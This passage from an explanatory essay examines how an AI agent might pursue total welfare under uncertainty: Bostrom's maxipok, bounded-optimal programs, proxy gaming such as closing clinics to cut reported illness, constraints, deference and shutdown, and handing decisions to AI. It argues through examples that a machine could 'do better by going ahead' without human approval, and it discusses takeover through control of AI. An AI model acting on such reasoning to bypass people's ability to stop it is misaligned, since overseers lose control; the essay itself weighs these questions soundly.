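An agent could avoid some of this by ignoring very small probabilities, but it would need a reason to choose one cut-off over another. A 1% chance that insects can suffer isn't especially small, and nobody has a well-tested way to tell whether the chance is 1% or 0.1%.

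### What detailed models of people would change

A superintelligence might avoid the communication problem almost entirely. Nisan and Segal note that finding the best division takes no communication if the values are already known. People work out what a bundle is worth when asked, rather than memorizing a billion separate numbers, and a machine with a good enough model of a person could do the same. The machine would still have to search for the best division, which is hard in the worst case. But Nisan and Segal thought communication was the worse obstacle in practice, since programs could already find the best division of hundreds of items when people's bids were known.

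Such a machine would also have less need for honest answers, because it could predict what Erika would really accept for her piano. People who knew this might behave strategically instead, for example by hiding how much they wanted something. The machine would have to detect this, and might have to watch them closely to do so. Being watched can make people's lives worse, so the calculation would also have to include the harm done by collecting the data.

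Hayek's problem would shrink more slowly, because a model of the shipper doesn't include which steamer is half empty today. The machine would need current information from almost everywhere. Hayek allowed that it was "just conceptually possible" for a single mind to have all of it. Phones and sensors now collect much that nobody could have gathered in 1945, but they don't record what people haven't noticed yet.

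Whiff and Poof might do better with a superintelligence to advise them. If both trusted it and it told them to push, each would have good reason to expect the other to push. The superintelligence would be in a harder position if it were playing against another superintelligence that it could neither predict nor talk to.

Better models would help least with comparing welfare between individuals and determining which beings have welfare at all. A perfect record of what Jones and Smith would choose doesn't show how to convert Jones's units of utility into Smith's. Knowledge of their brains could narrow the range of possible conversions, if we accept Harsanyi's assumption that similar people in similar states feel much the same. The assumption is much weaker for a bee, and weaker still for a learning algorithm. A machine could predict every movement a bee will ever make without knowing whether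 the bee feels anything. Building a more detailed model of the bee to find out would raise the same question about the model.

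## How an artificial agent could pursue welfare with limited foresight

An artificial agent would have to act long before anyone knew what a bee feels or how today's policies will turn out by the year 4000. A chess program faces a similar problem on a smaller scale. It can't follow every line of play to the end, so it looks perhaps a dozen moves ahead and then applies an evaluation function, a quick estimate of how good a position is. In his talk on crucial considerations, Bostrom describes a typical one, which combines the value of each side's pieces, their mobility, the safety of the kings and control of the centre. Chess masters know from long experience that advantages in these areas tend to lead to a win.

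Bostrom asks what could play this part for a utilitarian. Economists do something similar when they judge a policy by national income, unemployment, inequality and the state of the environment. But a utilitarian needs an estimate that accounts for the whole future.

### Aiming for an acceptable outcome

Bostrom suggests maxipok, the rule of thumb that an agent should maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome for humanity. He doubts that humanity will stay roughly as it is for very long. It may die out, which is permanent, or it may develop advanced technology and spread through space, in which case it would probably last for an extremely long time. If he is right, an agent can stop looking ahead once it reaches one of these two outcomes, much as a chess player who is a queen up needn't work out exactly how she will win. Bostrom also counts a future as a failure if people settle space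 but waste what they find there.

Maxipok ignores differences between unacceptable outcomes. Suppose an acceptable future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0 and a future full of misery is worth −1,000:

| | Acceptable future | Extinction | Misery | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90% | 10% | 0% | 90 |
| Policy B | 92% | 5% | 3% | 62 |

Maxipok favours policy B, although A has the higher expected value. Bostrom accepts that maxipok has exceptions like this. He also mentions acts that make the future slightly better or worse without affecting whether it is acceptable.

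He says any rule practical enough to use has to rest on empirical assumptions, and thinks maxipok is a reasonable compromise between assuming little and helping a lot. Maxipok assumes, among other things, that the fork is lasting. In Tarsney's model, spending $1 million on preventing extinction is worth only 3.4 QALYs in expectation if events that would cancel the benefit happen once every thousand years on average, even if people settle other stars. Nobody can correct estimates of a civilisation's future the way chess masters correct theirs, by playing more games, because nobody has seen how such a future ends.

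### Signposts

Maxipok is still too abstract to settle most choices, so Bostrom looks for signposts, which are things a utilitarian would want more or less of. A good signpost is "visible from afar", meaning that an agent can tell whether a particular act would increase it. The agent must also have strong reason to believe either that increasing it would be good or that increasing it would be bad.

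More expected value is better by definition, but nobody can see which acts increase it. By contrast, anyone could count the people in Bostrom's lecture room and think of ways to attract more, but it is hard to say whether a fuller room would make the world better.

His tentative list from 2014 includes faster progress on controlling AI, more international cooperation, and slower progress in computer hardware, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. He thinks faster computers would leave less time to prepare for advanced AI and allow people with less understanding to build it. But if nanotechnology were about to wipe us out, he might prefer to get AI sooner and hope it helped. He finds it very hard to tell whether economic growth is good or bad on balance.

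Following signposts can lead to strange conclusions. Bostrom imagines a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. Her main effect on the long-run future might be to make advanced AI arrive slightly sooner, so she may have made the world worse in expectation. The example also shows how hard it is to find a signpost that is both easy to follow and widely agreed to be good. We can measure computing power and economic growth fairly easily, but people disagree about whether more would be good. Almost everyone would like the world to be wiser, but it is hard to say which acts would make it so.

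### Arguments that keep reversing

Bostrom calls a consideration crucial if it would overturn a plan rather than just adjust it. A hiker might carefully work out how much water to carry and which direction to walk, and then notice that her compass needle has come loose. A deliberation ladder is a series of crucial considerations that point in opposite directions. His main example is someone deciding whether to vote:

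1. She should vote, to help the better candidate win.
2. She shouldn't, because one vote almost never decides an election.
3. She should, because even a one in several million chance of helping millions of people is worth a trip to the polling station.
4. She shouldn't, because her vote matters only if the election is close. In that case about half the voters prefer the worse candidate, so either the candidates are almost equally good or voters are very bad judges.
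5. She should, because she is a better judge than most voters.
6. She shouldn't, because nearly everyone believes that about themselves.

Bostrom adds several more steps, about how her friends would react and what else she could do with her time, and says he sees no reason to think these are the last.

Suppose each new consideration has a 20% chance of reversing the conclusion. After five more, the chance of having the same conclusion as now is ½ × (1 + 0.6⁵), or about 54%. If each has only a 2% chance of reversing it, the chance is about 91%.

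Bostrom thinks utilitarians encounter these ladders more often than people with ordinary aims do. Billions of people have tried to stay healthy and raise families, and they have learned from the results. Evolution may also have given us desires that we can usually find ways to satisfy. Utilitarians care about distant civilisations that nobody has experience of. They also value outcomes in proportion to their size, whereas hardly anyone thinks raising a thousand children would be a thousand times better than raising one. Their goal is hard to interpret in some cases, such as if the universe is infinite. Bostrom also thinks we may be approaching a turning point such as superintelligence, and that philosophers have only recently found ways of thinking that reveal these considerations.

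He offers some partial remedies. The agent should avoid hasty acts, especially irreversible ones, and look for considerations it has missed. When it finds a new argument, it should revise its estimates less than the argument seems to require, because a later argument may reverse the revision. It can also help civilisation learn to use its powers more wisely. An agent that is unsure about utilitarianism could imagine a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and do what the parliament would decide. An agent that is partly selfish could give more weight to its selfish aims until its altruistic reasoning settles. These last two remedies don't help a strict act utilitarian, for whom only total welfare matters.

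DiGiovanni doubts that supposedly robust aims escape cluelessness. Saving money for a better opportunity might leave something urgent unfunded. Helping a democracy win a race to build advanced AI might spread its values, but it might also make an uncontrollable AI more likely. DiGiovanni accepts that someone who promoted peace and careful thought in 1800 would probably have made the next two centuries better, but he considers this weak evidence about effects on a cosmic scale, where different causes may dominate. If he is right, an agent that follows Bostrom's remedies has no grounds for thinking it does better or worse than one that ignores them.

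### The best program for the machine

Bostrom's advice concerns what an agent should aim for, but its designers also have to decide how much it should calculate. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian argue that designers should ask which program would do best on the hardware they have, rather than which choice is ideal. A chess program that searched every line to the end would eventually find the right move, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time.

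They call an agent bounded-optimal if its program has the highest value of

V(l, M, E)

among all the programs that its hardware can run. Here l is the program, M is the machine and E is the range of situations it might face, each weighted by its probability. The designers compare whole programs, including the time each takes to reach a decision. The machine therefore doesn't have to decide how long to spend deciding, because the designers have already chosen a program that settles this.

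Suppose a machine has to plan the evacuation of a town in 12 steps, with ten options at each step, and can examine a million positions a second. It can use a crude estimate that counts how many people have left, or a better one that also checks whether the roads ahead are clear but takes a hundred times as long. The last column gives invented figures for how many lives each method would save on average if it finished in time.

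| Method | Positions examined | Time | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search all 12 steps | 10¹² | 11.6 days | 100 |
| Search 8 steps, then use the crude estimate | 100 million | 100 seconds | 60 |
| Search 6 steps, then use the good estimate | 1 million | 100 seconds | 90 |
| Search 6 steps, then use the crude estimate | 1 million | 1 second | 50 |

If the flood will arrive in an hour, the best program is the one that searches six steps ahead and uses the good estimate. The full search would find the ideal plan, but it would finish eleven days after the flood. In this example, using 100 seconds to improve the estimate helps far more than using them to look two steps further ahead.

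Russell and Subramanian prove that with a fixed deadline, the best program of this simple kind runs the highest-quality method that finishes in time. If delay instead does harm at a steady rate, the best method has the highest quality after subtracting that harm. If one person dies for each hour of delay, the 278-hour full search has a net value of 100 − 278 = −178 lives, while the third method still saves about 90.

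A bounded-optimal machine will often miss the best available plan, but a utilitarian has no reason to replace its program if no other program would do better on the same machine.

This program may be very hard to find. The number of different programs that could fit in 8 megabytes of memory has about 20 million digits, and Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know which of them plays chess best. Designers must also be able to fill in the last column of the table. They can test an evacuation program on past and simulated floods, but they can't test advice about the next 2,500 years this way.

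### When the estimate is the target

A good estimate of welfare can become unreliable when a machine searches many plans for the one that scores best on it. Suppose a machine judges health policies by the number of illnesses that doctors report. Most plans that lower this number make people healthier, but one in 100,000 lowers it enormously by other means, such as closing the clinics. If the machine compares 100 plans, the chance that they include such a plan is only 0.1%. If it compares a million, it will almost certainly find at least one, and that plan will have the highest score. The machine that can compare more plans then does more harm, even though it uses the same measure.

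People could ban the closing of clinics, but they may not be able to foresee every trick. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, illustrates this by imagining that ants have made humans serve them. In one scenario, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, release the anteaters beside ant colonies and kill them with spears, although an anteater sometimes eats a lot of ants first. The ants couldn't have prohibited this in advance because they have no concept of a farm.

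An evaluation function that sums welfare over the next few decades is still a proxy for total welfare, even if it measures those decades perfectly. Maxipok and Bostrom's signposts are also proxies, because they too stand in for total welfare. Relying on a proxy is most dangerous where the agent has the most power and the least feedback, which is also where it most needs a substitute for calculating every consequence of its actions.

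### Limits on what the agent may do

Designers could make the agent's task manageable by limiting how far ahead it looks. But an agent that counts only the next 100 years would bury toxic waste in drums that last 101 years if they were slightly cheaper than drums that last a thousand. Chess programmers call a similar fault the horizon effect. A program may delay losing a piece until the loss falls just beyond the moves it examines, and so treat the piece as saved. Designers can reduce the problem by giving the agent an estimate of how good the world is when the 100 years end, but they then need a way to make that estimate.

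A discount rate avoids the sudden cut-off by counting welfare for less the later it comes. At 1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 145 deaths in 500 years, or 440 million deaths in 2,000 years. A utilitarian could accept this if the 1% stood for the yearly chance that an act's effects would disappear. But if the agent knows the later deaths will happen, act utilitarianism gives it no reason to count them for less.

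The agent could also try to keep its options open. Suppose that draining a marsh is equally likely to raise welfare by 60 or lower it by 40, so its expected value is +10. If waiting ten years would lower welfare by 5 but reveal which outcome to expect, the agent should wait, because it could then drain the marsh only if this would be good, for an expected value of +25 (0.5 × 60 − 5). If waiting would reveal nothing, it would only lower welfare by 5. Ten years may be enough to show whether the drained land will flood, but not how draining it will affect people in 2,500 years.

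Designers could also give the agent fixed constraints, such as a ban on killing. Suppose that over its lifetime it will face one case where killing one person really would save six, and ten where it wrongly believes this. Without the ban, it would kill 11 people to save six. The ban therefore prevents five deaths overall, although it leads to a worse result in the one genuine case. It would have no such advantage if the agent made five or fewer of these mistakes. Ruth has the same kind of reason for keeping her promises.

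Conitzer's scenarios, in which humans look after ants, show how constraints can stop an agent from helping when it understands far more than those who wrote them. In one, the humans may do only things that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal, so many colonies collapse. In another, they may only give advice. They can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infectious disease. In a third, the ant hill is sacred, so the humans fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants on Earth but can't offer them a modified ant hill in space, even if the ants would have liked one.

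Conitzer assumes a gap in intelligence as large as the one between humans and ants. He notes that many researchers working on such limits may have a more modest AI in mind. If people can, with enough help, understand an AI's options, they have a much better chance of writing sensible constraints.

### Deferring to people

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposes building machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain what these are and learn about them from what people do. A machine like this has a reason to let people stop it, because their objection is evidence that its plan is bad.

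Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of being worth +40 and a 40% chance of being worth −50. Going ahead without asking has an expected value of 24 − 20 = 4. If the machine asks people who know which it is, they will approve the plan only if it is good, and asking is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24. If they make the wrong choice a fraction q of the time, asking is worth

24(1 − q) − 20q = 24 − 44q

Asking people first is worth more than the 4 expected from going ahead as long as q, the chance that they misjudge the plan, is below about 45%. People might easily do that well when judging a plan's effects on their own lives. If they are no better than chance at judging its effects over centuries, asking is worth only 2, and the machine does better in expectation by going ahead. But this assumes the machine's own probabilities and values are sound, and people who doubt that still have good reason to insist on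 being able to stop it.

Human preferences also differ from total welfare. The machine can't watch how people in the year 4000 behave, and people alive today may care little about those future people or about insects. An act utilitarian would want the machine to count everyone's welfare, even when this conflicts with what living people want.

Conitzer's last scenario applies this approach to the ants. A council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and concludes that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that understood physics would be a very different creature. He objects that if the council decided instead to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for them, not their wishes. A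 utilitarian who thinks that welfare consists of pleasure might see nothing wrong with that.

### Checking advice about the distant future

People who rely on an AI's advice need some way to tell whether it is good. Suppose an AI picks the better of two acts 51% of the time, judged by their total consequences. We would need the results of nearly 7,000 choices to have even a 50% chance of distinguishing this from guesswork at the usual 5% significance level. We don't have even one such result, because the consequences of every act are still unfolding and we never see what the other act would have led to.

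We could ask several AI systems and see whether they agree. If five systems were each right 51% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 51.9% of the time. Raising this to 95% would take about 6,800 systems. Systems trained on much the same books and websites will probably share many mistakes, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence.

A more promising check is to ask the AI for predictions that can be tested sooner. If it recommends a school reform because it will make people more cooperative and eventually prevent wars, researchers can find out within a decade or two whether people have become more cooperative. They can also ask another system for the strongest objections to the AI's argument. These checks can expose bad advice, and a system that passes many of them deserves more trust than one that fails. But they can't show how the extra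 cooperation will affect people many centuries later.

### Handing decisions to AI systems

If AI systems become much wiser than people, it might be better to let them decide. The blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that such systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He wrote this personal essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation.

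He gives three reasons for the handoff. AI systems could be designed to be virtuous, whereas humans didn't evolve to be. The systems could also become far more intelligent than we are and decide quickly enough to keep up with rapid technological change.

He wants them to think carefully about ethics and change their minds when they find good arguments, rather than simply preserve today's values. Every past society has made serious moral mistakes, and ours probably has too. He guesses that a future based on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of the best future, and that a future without moral guidance would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. If so, maxipok's "acceptable" outcomes could differ in value by a factor of more than a hundred. Both guesses depend on which theory of value is right.

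Bentham's Bulldog would wait for strong evidence that the systems had no hidden aims. They would also need to be good at philosophy, be willing to revise their values, and have consistent preferences. He would first test them on smaller decisions, such as running a company. This is sensible, but success in business is little evidence of skill at judging effects over the next thousand years, because we can tell from a company's profits within a few years whether its decisions were good.

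Testing how well AI systems do philosophy is also difficult. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that we generally can't verify answers to philosophical questions, so it is less clear how AI systems would learn those answers. In an interview for Forethought's podcast, he discusses letting AI systems design tests for one another. The interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, doubts that repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

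In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that AI systems will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them. The AI Philosophy Competition, which Forethought is funding, is one attempt to find out how well they can do philosophy now. The organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027. Philosophers will judge the entries, so the results can show whether an AI's work impresses experts, but not whether its conclusions are true.

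People could instead take advice from AI systems and keep the final say. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to giving a beginner a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. He also thinks people would reject the advice they most needed, such as advice about the suffering of wild animals. But we know Carlsen is better than a beginner because he wins. If an AI recommended something that looked terrible for the sake of benefits a thousand years later, we would have no comparable record to rely on.

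Keeping the final say may also give humans less control than it seems to. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, distinguishes letting AI systems make decisions from trusting systems that could harm us if they chose to. He counts a decision as handed over if a human basically does whatever the AI recommends, even if the human formally approves it. A reader of the post adds that a president who makes every decision himself, but relies on an AI's briefings, may be in much the same position. This is especially likely with advice about the distant future, since the president has little else to go on.

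Others object that the handoff would take away people's right to govern themselves. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand decisions to representatives. He also expects conscious digital minds to vastly outnumber humans, so refusing them power could exclude far more beings than it protects. As a compromise, he suggests letting humans keep control of the solar system while AI systems decide what happens elsewhere. An act utilitarian would object to people losing power only if it reduced total welfare, but most people care about self-government for its own sake.

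A government or company might also try to seize power by controlling the AI. Bentham's Bulldog suggests an international project to build it, or a rule that leading systems from different companies must agree on a plan before anyone carries it out. These measures could make a takeover harder when power is first transferred. But anyone who later retrained the systems would control everything they ran, however virtuous the systems had been at first.

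Bentham's Bulldog would like an early handoff to be reversible, through a legal process that lets humans take back control. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems might hand decisions back themselves, and advises people to keep their decision-making institutions in the meantime. Either arrangement could limit the damage from mistakes that people notice early enough. If an AI's farming policy caused a famine, people would notice within a year or two and could take back control, but they might never notice a policy that made life slightly worse for the next ten thousand years.
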